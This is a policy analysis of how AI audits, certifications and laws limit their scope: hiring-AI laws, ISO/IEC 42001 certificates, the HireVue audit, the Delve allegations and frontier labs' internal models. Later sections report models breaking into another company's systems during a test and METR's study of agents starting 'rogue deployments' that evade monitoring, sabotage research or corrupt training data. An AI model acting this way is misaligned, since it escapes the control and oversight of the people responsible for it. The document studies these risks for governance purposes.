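Another option is to cover more systems and require less of each. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, Illinois has since January 2026 required employers to tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions, under a broad definition of AI, and has banned uses that have a discriminatory effect. An Illinois employer gains less from arguing that its tool is unimportant, because the ban applies whether or not the tool outweighs other factors. From October 2027, Connecticut will require detailed notices but no audits, and only when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision. Employers there will therefore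 be able to argue, much as in New York, that their tool does not matter enough to be covered. Applicants in both states may learn more about who uses AI, but they will not get the independent bias audit that New York requires.

A public record of decisions that the rule does not apply would keep the audit and make an organisation's silence easier to interpret. Each entry could briefly give the tool's name, what the organisation uses it for, which part of the definition the organisation thinks the tool does not meet, the reason and the date. Organisations with no tool would record that too.

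Suppose New York had required employers without a published audit to record why they had none. Of the 267 employers in the Cornell study that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published audits. Perhaps 150 others would have recorded that the law did not cover their tools, and 80 that they used no such tools. The remaining 23 would have broken the law by recording nothing, whatever their reason. The city could also check a random sample of the 150. If a tenth of them were wrong, checking 30 would reveal at least one error about 97% of the time.

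Outsiders could compare entries too. If twenty employers used the same program and only one considered it covered, a journalist could ask the other nineteen how their hiring differed. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex because the company had published its framework, its rating of the model and its reason for not applying the safeguards. A job applicant in New York gets no such information from an employer that has decided its tool is not covered.

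A register would have drawbacks. Lawyers would soon produce a standard paragraph about meaningful human involvement, and many employers would copy it. Some companies would worry that an entry could help someone sue them, and might drop a useful tool instead of explaining it. A register would also miss any system the organisation had overlooked. False entries would be common if nobody checked them, although a false statement is easier to punish than silence.

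## Certificates that cover one product or process

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, so an organisation can choose which part of its AI work to submit without any dispute over whether a legal definition applies. The lender could get a certificate that covers only its chatbot and display the certificate on its home page above the loan application form.

### What the certificate certifies

The certificate covers the lender's AI management system, meaning its routines for managing AI, not the AI itself. For the chatbot, the lender would have to show that somebody is in charge of it and that staff have assessed its risks, monitor it, and act on what they find. An assessor from a certification body checks a sample of the evidence.

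The assessor examines the lender's management system and does not establish that the chatbot is safe. Suppose the chatbot answers 4% of questions about fees wrongly. The management system may still meet the standard if the lender has measured the error rate, recorded it and given reasons for accepting it. A lender with a faultless chatbot but no records would fail. According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", although it includes a checklist of them. BSI, a certification body, says the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation.

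One advantage of certifying routines over testing models is that routines last longer. According to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*, a certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year to check that the system still works. At the usual pace, a frontier developer would release about ten major models in that time. A test of the first model would reveal little about the tenth, but a good routine for assessing new models would apply to both. The reader still has to trust that the routine produces good decisions.

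### The scope statement and the statement of applicability

The organisation writes a scope statement, which defines the AI systems, components and roles that its management system covers. An organisation can produce AI, provide it to others or use it, and BSI notes that each role carries its own responsibilities. The software company that sells the chatbot and the lender that uses it could both hold certificates for the same product but have different duties under them. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, reminds customers who build on its services that they remain responsible for defining their own scope.

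The standard requires the organisation to consider its circumstances and the people its AI affects when it draws this boundary, but not to include every system it has. The scope statement can list only what is inside. Unlike a company using the carve-out method, the lender would not have to name what it left out, and could describe its certified chatbot without mentioning its loan model.

A second document, the statement of applicability, lists the controls the organisation has adopted and its reasons for leaving others out. The organisation compares its controls with those in an annex to the standard so that it does not miss one by accident. A lender that buys its chatbot ready-made could reasonably leave out controls over the collection of training data. But if it had trained its loan model on its own past decisions, leaving them out would remove a check on one of the most likely sources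 of bias against older applicants. A system can therefore be within the scope and still lack an important control, so a reader needs to check both documents.

Certificates for information security under an older standard, ISO/IEC 27001, use the same pair of documents. EY CertifyPoint (2024), a certification body, issued one to AWS that applies to the services and locations in its scope section, and to the security requirements in version 2023.02 of the statement of applicability, dated 12 September 2023. Customers can ask for that version to find out which controls AWS had adopted. The certificate also applies to affiliates that are responsible for the services or contribute to them, whereas a developer that writes a safety framework about what "we" will do leaves open whether its affiliates are included.

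EY CertifyPoint warns on another AWS certificate, for cloud security, that its assessments rely on samples and that the certificate does not express "any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation, but few people who see a certification badge on a website will have read this warning.

A certificate can also cover the product a buyer is considering without addressing the buyer's main concern. AWS has added Kiro, an AI tool for writing software, to the scope of its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security. That certificate is relevant to a customer who worries about leaks of its source code, but gives little help to one who worries that Kiro will write faulty programs. BSI points out that an ISO/IEC 27001 scope does not automatically extend to the governance of AI. Kiro's announcement names the standard and explains what it covers, but a buyer who remembers only that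 an AI product is "ISO certified" could easily confuse information security with AI governance.

### Four companies' certificates

Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* lists four services covered by the original certificate, including Transcribe, which turns speech into text, and Bedrock, on which customers build applications with generative models. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists two versions of its office assistant, Copilot. Google and Salesforce list broader groups of products.

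| Company | Products named | Dates given | Broader wording on the same page |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, as described by Patil | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract, Transcribe | Certificate announced November 2024, first surveillance audit November 2025 | Further assurances about "the AWS commitment to responsible AI" |
| Google Cloud | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace, Gemini app | None | A "comprehensive and continually improving model for AI risk management" |
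| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | None, but "regular" audits | A "pivotal achievement in our dedication to responsible AI" |
| Salesforce | Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce, Slack AI | 30 September 2025 to 29 September 2028 | Only general remarks about the benefits of the standard |

Microsoft's wording goes furthest beyond the scope of its certificate. It tells customers that the certification gives them additional assurance over how it applies its Responsible AI Standard, an internal policy that is not specific to Copilot. An assessor who examined Copilot can provide evidence of how Microsoft applies the policy to that product, but not to others. However, Microsoft lists the two products under a heading about services in scope, and later states that the assessor's conclusion is about Microsoft 365 Copilot. It also tells customers who want their own certificate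 that they must hire an assessor to examine how they have set up Copilot. This is useful advice, because a company could mistakenly give even a well-managed assistant access to its personnel files.

AWS's wording is also broader than the four certified services. Patil writes of customers' ability to build AI applications responsibly "using AWS services", without repeating which ones. But the first paragraph names the four, and a link further down leads to the full list of certified services, which may have grown since 2024.

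Google's scope, Google Cloud Platform, sounds much wider than AWS's, but the platform is a large collection of services and the short public page does not list them. A buyer checking one service would have to look up the certificate in a public register, whose address Google provides. Salesforce puts its product names in the page title, where they are easy to see.

All four companies name the certified products on the page where they promote the certificate, so none of this amounts to a mismatch. A reader who finishes the page can tell that the whole company wasn't examined. The full certificates may still contain limits that these summaries omit.

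### The audit of HireVue's hiring software

HireVue sells software that employers use to interview job candidates by video and, if they choose, to score them with algorithms. In 2019, AI researchers called its use of facial analysis "digital snake oil", according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to look for bias. The audit is now several years old, but enough of ORCAA's report and HireVue's announcement is public to compare the two.

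ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of the software, ready-made assessments for people at the start of their careers. Candidates answered questions on a webcam and played psychometric games. Algorithms then scored them in eight areas, such as communication and adaptability, and ranked them. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

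ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher, and groups that represented minority and neuro-atypical candidates, then worked with HireVue on a list of fixes. One fix concerned the roughly 5% of videos that the software set aside for a human because they had too little content to score. The rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring short answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often the software set videos aside. ORCAA did not report whether the change made those candidates more likely to get an interview, and it relied on HireVue's statements about which fixes were complete.

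The audit left out custom assessments, in which the algorithm predicts an outcome the client has chosen, such as sales or performance review scores. If a client's managers had underrated women for years, an algorithm designed to predict their ratings could learn to do the same. Tests of a ready-made score for adaptability would not reveal that bias.

In its announcement, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA as finding that the company's "assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had written "The assessments" in a report about HireVue's ready-made assessments, and HireVue replaced "The" with its own name in brackets. The next sentence of the announcement identified the early-career assessment but called it "a representative use case". This conflicts with ORCAA's report, which described the case as "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business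 and noted that ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a challenging one.

The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reported that several publications accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI for bias, thought the analysis was very thoughtful but that HireVue had damaged the whole field by turning it into "marketing collateral". ORCAA had not examined the algorithms' code or training data, although HireVue said it had not restricted access. According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, people who wanted to check the audit's limits had to sign a legal agreement before they could read the eight-page report.

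HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had been open to a wider audit and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case. She also said the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took. Even if the software overlapped, that doesn't make the audited use representative. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reported that only about 20% of customers used the predictive scoring. HireVue had a little over 700 customers, so around 140 used the scoring, and the audit covered one of the ways they could use it.

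If Zuloaga's account is right, HireVue did not game the scope. The auditor wanted a narrow subject and a hard case, and the problem began with the announcement. Critics should also be careful not to make an audit look riskier than saying nothing. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would find a problem the company could not fix. HireVue had no obligation to hire an auditor, and from January 2023 it went further, with outside audits of its competency-based and game-based algorithms across several job levels and use cases, in line with New York City's proposed rules.

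### The allegations against Delve

ORCAA did the work it described, but in March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a US start-up, of helping to produce reports without any genuine examination. Delve sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), Delve had been valued at $300 million.

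*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) is a post by a writer who claimed to work for a client of the company Delve. It alleges that Delve drafted auditors' conclusions before any independent review and gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that nobody had held. It also alleges that customers could publish a web page listing their security measures before doing any work, and that the page for the writer's own company listed a simulated attack and data recovery exercises that had never taken place.

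Much of the evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet of clients' reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) states that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical standard wording, down to the grammatical errors. It also states that all 259 Type II reports, which cover how controls worked over a period, had the same auditor's conclusion, with the same word missing from one sentence.

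Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the allegations. Delve says that it issues no reports, that licensed auditors test the controls independently and sign their own opinions, and that the documents it supplied were templates for customers to edit. It also argues that reports under the same standards will naturally overlap.

That is a fair answer to part of the evidence. Accountants use a lot of prescribed wording, and one template can spread a typing error to hundreds of honest reports. The figures show that the reports had a common draft, but they do not show that the auditors skipped testing. A template is a weaker explanation for another allegation IANS describes, that auditors' conclusions were written before the observation periods had ended. An auditor cannot know whether a control worked for a whole period until that period is over. The early text might have been a placeholder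 that the auditor was willing to change, but only the auditors' working papers could show whether it was.

In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, published in April, the company's chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers and admitted that Delve had fallen short of its own standard as it grew. It had removed some audit firms from its network, offered every active customer a free new audit, and stopped any automation that interacted with auditors' work. Kaushik also accused an attacker of buying the product under false pretences, stealing data and using it for a smear campaign. He disputes the accuracy of the documents as well, which does not depend on how someone obtained them.

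Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that several clients were moving to rivals. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the allegations.

Accountants were worried about this market before the post appeared. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported warnings that the push for quick, cheap reports could reduce their quality. In May, the AICPA advised the accountants who review other firms' work on how to handle SOC 2 risks. Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice president, said some firms were "leaning too heavily" on outside platforms, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. These warnings make the general problem more credible, but they don't prove anything about Delve.

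### How fabrication differs from a narrow scope

If the allegations are true, Delve's customers received fabricated reports, which is a different problem from the narrow scope of the report HireVue announced. A fabricated report can list every system and control in the company, because adding another takes no work when nobody tests it. Anyone who repeated the tests would get different results, whereas repeating the tests in a genuine but narrow report would give much the same results and reveal nothing about what lay outside its scope.

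Narrow scopes and fabricated reports also leave different traces. A loan applicant who had the lender's scope statement and a list of its AI systems could work out that the certificate does not cover the loan model. A customer with one fabricated report might notice nothing wrong, because copied wording shows only when the report is compared with other companies' reports. The copying in Delve's reports came to light only after several hundred of them leaked. Fabrication can also show in inconsistent dates and in records of events that staff know never happened, but outsiders can rarely check these.

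Fabricated evidence and narrow scope also need different remedies. A new audit could replace the invented evidence for one of Delve's customers, but the scope would stay just as narrow unless the customer widened it. Adding the loan model to a fabricated report would give applicants another false statement to rely on.

Fabrication can still undermine honest assessments, because assessors rely on each other's work. Cybersecurity was outside ORCAA's expertise, so it accepted HireVue's assurances about data security, which rested on HireVue's SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 credentials. Nothing suggests those credentials were false, but ORCAA would have had no way to tell if they had been. Investors can be affected too. Corporate Compliance Insights wrote that at least one listed company had reportedly advertised its SOC 2 status in SEC filings based on a Delve report.

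### The case for certifying stable products first

Companies have good reasons to certify a stable product first. An assessor needs records of routines in operation, and a chatbot that has run for a year has produced some, while an experimental model that changes every week may have none worth examining. Staff also learn from the first certification how to prepare for the next. Many companies that certify only a few products would realistically certify none otherwise.

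The four certificates do not fit well with the worry that companies will certify their dullest products and leave out the dangerous ones. Textract, which extracts text from scanned documents, is fairly dull, but Bedrock, the Gemini app, Copilot and Agentforce (which businesses use to build AI agents) are among their owners' most prominent AI products.

The defence works only if the company states the boundary wherever it advertises the certificate. EY CertifyPoint already requires any promotion of the AWS cloud security certificate to "adhere to the scope and nature of certification". The lender could comply with two sentences on its home page: "Our management of the chatbot that answers questions about fees is certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate does not cover the system that screens loan applications." A small badge has no room for this, but it can link to a page that states the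 boundary. HireVue could have avoided much of the criticism by including ORCAA's sentence about custom assessments in its announcement.

An organisation's explanation that it is starting with one product also becomes weaker as the years pass. Unlike the SEC staff's exemption for acquisitions, ISO/IEC 42001 sets no deadline for extending the scope. The lender could renew the chatbot's certificate every three years and never include the loan model. If it says it is starting with the chatbot, it should also say when it expects to certify the loan model.

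## Leaving out internal use of AI models

The certificates for Copilot, Bedrock and the Gemini app cover products that customers can use. Frontier developers also use AI models inside their own organisations before or without releasing them publicly, which is called internal deployment. Their staff often work with a new model well before its release.

Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic by 24 February 2026, at least six weeks before it was announced on 7 April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated the day of the announcement, describes it as the company's most capable to date. An assessor who examined every Claude model on sale on 1 March could have reached a correct conclusion about all of them without learning anything about the strongest model that staff were using.

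### From training to release

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish internal deployment from development by whether the model is already doing useful work for the company. They point out that a model can cross this line gradually, as a few researchers try it and then a team comes to rely on it, without anyone deciding to deploy it.

The table follows a model through these stages, combining the developers' own rules with Kwon and Casper's account of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025. Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how signatories will comply with the AI Act.

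| Stage | What happens | What begins |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer builds the model and tests unfinished versions | Risk assessment under the EU's Code of Practice, if the AI Act covers the model |
| First staff use | Some employees try the model on real work | A short review at Anthropic; a review at OpenAI since November 2026; confidential quarterly summaries to state officials on the risks of internal use |
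| Extensive staff use | Employees rely on the model for code, research or data | A review of the risk assessments under both state laws |
| Release | Customers or the public get access | A system card; public transparency reports under both state laws; a detailed Model Report under the EU's Code |

Most of what outsiders can read about a particular model begins in the last row of the table. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview in April, along with a risk report on whether the model might act on its own in ways that lead to serious harm. Anthropic's staff were already using the model heavily by then.

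Anthropic's own policy can require publication sooner. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the version that took effect on 24 February, mentions a 30-day deadline for analysing a new internal model. Counted from that date, the deadline would have been 26 March, twelve days before the announcement. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, the online post mentioned earlier, accuses the company of not publishing on time. But in the policy's current wording, the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, not when staff first use it. Outsiders can't see when the company makes that determination, even if they know when it announced the model.

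### Why developers treat internal use differently

Developers have good reasons to apply lighter rules to their own staff's use of models. They know who their employees are, whereas a customer may be anonymous. Researchers also need "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and are not intended for sale. Developers train many versions of each model, and fully testing every one would take a lot of time for little benefit. They also worry that detailed disclosures about unreleased models would reach competitors.

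Staff use can itself reveal problems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks. The staff encountered new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved its monitoring and then restored access. If OpenAI had released the model to customers first, they would have encountered the failures instead.

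The same case shows why staff use needs separate assurance, since these faults had not appeared in the model's earlier tests. Kwon and Casper also argue that internal models often have fewer safeguards and more power than public ones. Unlike a customer's chatbot, which cannot change the developer's servers, an internal research model may be able to read the company's code, start training runs and direct other models. An employee could misuse this access or give the model a badly written instruction.

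Internal use also affects later products. If an internal model writes the code and training data for its successor, its faults can carry over. An assessor who tests the successor at release may miss these faults, or may find them but be unable to tell where they came from.

The argument that staff are trustworthy also depends on whether "staff" includes outside contractors, like those on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms.

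### What the laws require for internal models

Kwon and Casper describe three gaps in the laws as they stood in January 2026. The scope is unclear, the rules assume that a model stays much the same after an assessment, and regulators lack the information to check what companies tell them.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers internal use? | Probably, when the developer puts a system into service for its own use | Yes, for large frontier developers | Yes, for large frontier developers whose models have a link to New York |
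| When must the developer look again? | When it has reasonable grounds to think its safety argument no longer holds | Every quarter, and when its own criteria say so | Every quarter, and when its own criteria say so |
| What do regulators receive? | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Confidential summaries, and incident reports within 15 days | Confidential summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a registration every two years |

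Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use depends on several provisions. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those it builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper do not think this exemption extends to a model that speeds up commercial product development. The duties for general-purpose models apply when a developer places a model on the market. This may not require a release, because a recital, an explanatory passage in the Act, treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system that it puts into service. A model with access to the company's code and tools would usually meet this description.

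They then say that EU regulators would not receive the detailed Model Report for a purely internal model, because the duty to submit one also depends on placing the model on the market. These two readings are hard to reconcile, since if the recital brings an internal model within the Act, that duty should arguably apply too. Until a regulator or court decides, a developer can read the Act either way. The 2026 amendments described earlier, on registration and high-risk uses, do not resolve this.

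The two state laws are clearer. Each defines "deploy" as giving a third party access, so the public transparency report is due when a model is released outside the company. But each also requires a large developer to explain in its published framework how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must review its assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively". Suppose 20 researchers use a model in its first week, 400 programmers in its third and nearly all 3,000 employees in its sixth. The developer could plausibly say that extensive use began in any of those weeks. It could also argue that the 20 researchers' use matters most because their model runs unattended all night.

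The second gap arises because internal models can change continuously. Customers want a product to stay stable, but a developer can retrain an internal model on its own code every week or connect it to new tools. Under all three laws, the developer largely decides when a change is big enough to matter. Small changes can add up over time, just as small subsidiaries can add up across a company. Twenty changes that each raise a model's score on some dangerous task by 2% together raise it by about 49%, yet the developer might judge each one too small to report.

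Quarterly summaries limit how long such changes can go unmentioned. But officials don't receive the underlying test results, and neither state law gives them a way to verify what the developer writes.

Regulators also need to know that a model exists before they can ask about it. Kwon and Casper illustrate this with a US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let officials request a developer's code, data and model weights. The bill's main sanction is a ban on releasing a model that does not comply, so it would not affect a model that the company never releases. Officials in New York can use its registration to see which developers to ask, but not which models those developers have. California has no register, but it protects certain employees who report safety concerns, which RAISE does not do.

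Kwon and Casper base their argument on the wording of the laws, so they show that an internal model could escape scrutiny but not how many have. They may also understate what EU officials can learn, because the EU's two-week notification rule would reveal a large internal model if the Act covers it. A developer deciding what to do now would need to check all three laws for changes since January.

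### Model 2

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed Model 2, a model the company had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for programming, agentic work and generating data. The Next Web reported that the model had not gone through all the tests Anthropic runs before deployment.

Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. thezvi reports that on Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of normal progress. In another test, models had to diagnose difficult problems from Anthropic's past research. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, and Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff. The second test is closer to what employees use the model for, so it is probably the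 better guide to the risks of internal use.

Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before making it widely available to staff, and at first limited it to places with better controls. But according to thezvi, this review was much shorter than a pre-release review. It consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible, and most of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. thezvi suggests that if internal use is the most dangerous stage, the main review should come before it. This would take a lot of work, because the company would have to repeat tests as the model changes, but the work becomes easier to justify as models become more capable.

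Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains "exploratory versions" that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. This is a good reason not to run every test on every version. It is less convincing for a model that staff use heavily, because the company depends on that model, whatever its original purpose.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Model 2 does not look like scope gaming, because a company trying to hide its best model would be unlikely to describe it in a public report. thezvi mentions several plausible reasons for the decision, such as that Anthropic designed the model for internal tasks or that releasing it would help competitors. But assurance that covers only released models would not have required Anthropic to publish anything about Model 2.

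### The July dispute over OpenAI's unreleased model

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a danger level above High, called Critical. It applies to a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI has said it will halt development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Because this promise covers development, it clearly applies to unreleased models.

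In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) asked outside experts whether the models had reached the Critical level. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it looked very much as if the unreleased model had. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project agreed, on a plain reading of the definition, but noted that it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and that the flaws in this incident might not qualify. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

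OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether either model met the definition. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, outsiders have no part in deciding which safeguards a model needs. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

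In the earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics could read OpenAI's rating and the reasons for it in the system card. They had no comparable document for the unreleased model, because system cards accompany releases. They had to compare an incident they had read about with a definition that OpenAI had not explained. Their suspicion was reasonable on that evidence, but nobody outside the company could confirm it.

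The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI was therefore publicly applying the threshold to a model it had not released. It described this evidence as separate from the July incident, which left open the question about the July model.

OpenAI also has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with the law, and its scope can differ from that of the Preparedness Framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it depends on specific thresholds for computing power, while the Preparedness Framework does not and may define catastrophic risk differently. An internal model could therefore fall under only one of them, so a claim that a model complies with "our framework" would be unclear unless the framework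 were named.

### Assessing the company at fixed intervals

A developer can assess the AI models it has in use on a particular date, much as a balance sheet lists everything a company owns on a given day, including things that aren't for sale. The developer lists the models and examines who uses each one, for what, and with which safeguards, then repeats the exercise a few months later. The assessment includes any model people are using, whether or not the developer plans to release it.

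Anthropic's Risk Reports partly follow this approach. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every public model in use on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports, either because they might act against the company's intentions in high-stakes settings or because they could automate research. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically.

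The comparison with earlier reports is a useful safeguard against gradual change. Suppose each new internal model is slightly riskier than the one before, and Anthropic leaves each one out as an insignificant step. The omitted models do not become the new baseline, so the difference from the last published model keeps growing until it is significant.

The policy leaves Anthropic to decide what counts as significant. Its test for internal models also omits chemical and biological weapons, although these risks can require a separate analysis of a public model. That omission makes sense if only trusted employees use internal models, but less sense if contractors also have access to them.

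Periodic reports can also leave long gaps. The August report described the situation as of 15 July. If staff had started using a new model on 16 July, the next regular report might not have appeared until mid-February 2027, seven months later. Anthropic's 30-day rule is meant to fill this gap, but it works only if the company promptly recognises that a new model is riskier.

A Risk Report also doesn't oblige a company to stop anything. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic regards this as an advantage, because staff can write more candidly when a bad finding will not automatically block a release. This is plausible, since people have a reason to soften a sentence that they know could delay a product for months. The disadvantage is that a company can publish a worrying report and carry on as before.

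Outside reviewers can make the reports more reliable, but the policy requires Anthropic to use one only in limited circumstances. It must do so when a report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot properly assess its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February report, recommends that Anthropic survey more employees about their use of its models and offer them more detailed answers to choose from. Assessing internal use depends on such information because testing a model alone does not show how much of the company's work it does.

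Kwon and Casper suggest adding triggers that apply between reports. A new assessment could be due when a model starts doing work the company relies on or gains access to sensitive systems. These triggers would cover a model like Model 2 even if its developer still considered it exploratory, but a regulator would find them hard to check. A limit on the total computing power a company may use to run an unassessed model would be easier to verify but cruder, because a harmless program that sorts documents could reach the limit long before a dangerous research agent did.

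### Reviews before staff use

OpenAI has since begun requiring a review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, when staff can use it, and another before external deployment. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, sets out these three stages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI also monitors most internal uses, including all those in which a model uses tools.

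This review addresses a weakness of periodic reports, because the company has to examine a model before staff start to depend on it. It will still miss a model that gradually comes into everyday use while everyone still calls it research. OpenAI also conducts the review itself, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to publish.

In September, OpenAI had proposed going further. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It conceded that these documents could not yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. If developers adopted this idea, a model would have a safety document before any employee used it for ordinary work.

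### Models that may never be released

Some AI models may stay in internal use and never be released. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, an Axios report published on 24 November. Mills reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

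According to these sources, the unreleased models were far more capable than the public ones, and an Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training.

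Kwon and Casper warn that if oversight concentrates on releases, companies may keep their most capable models where oversight is weakest. Nothing in Mills's report suggests that either company is considering holding back a model to avoid paperwork. A developer that never sells its best model gives up far more money than it would save on a system card. The employees say their concern is safety, and holding back a dangerous model may well be the right decision. But it would also mean there is no release, the event that now prompts most published safety documents.

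Mills describes some people who would let outsiders benefit from an internal model through specialised products, for example in science or mathematics, without giving them the model itself. An assessor who examined only the product would see selected results and learn little about what the model was doing for the developer's own staff. The assessor's conclusion would cover the internal model and its uses inside the company only if the agreement with the assessor named them.

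## Limits on what the assessor may see, test and publish

An agreement can name every internal model and still leave readers knowing little about them. Suppose the lender now hires an assessor to examine both its chatbot and its loan model. The contract gives the assessor ten working days and access only to last spring's loan decisions. It also lets the lender remove confidential passages from the report or stop its publication. Each of these terms can limit what the assessor finds or what a loan applicant gets to read.

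Such contracts are mostly confidential. METR, the research organisation that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, is unusual in publishing much of what it agreed to, so most of the evidence on how these terms work comes from METR itself.

### The terms of METR's pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Its scope looks broad. METR assessed whole companies rather than single models, and each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

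METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could include in the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments. This arrangement gave METR more independence than some of its earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for approval.

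The assessment covered one month, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and one danger. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, and keep it going despite the company's security and monitoring. This subject is in the subtitle, but a reader who remembers only that METR assessed risk at four leading developers could easily think the assessment covered more. For example, the overall conclusion does not cover criminals who misuse a public chatbot.

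It also leaves out other ways in which an AI system might act against its developer. Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 covered eight, including a persistent rogue deployment, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). An agent could also weaken safety research or corrupt the training data of later models. It could do either while working on a task an employee had given it, without any rogue deployment.

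### Silent withdrawal

Each company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Four companies stayed to the end, and outsiders cannot tell whether any others started and left. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that for work on unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer they are working with, and they use a codename for it.

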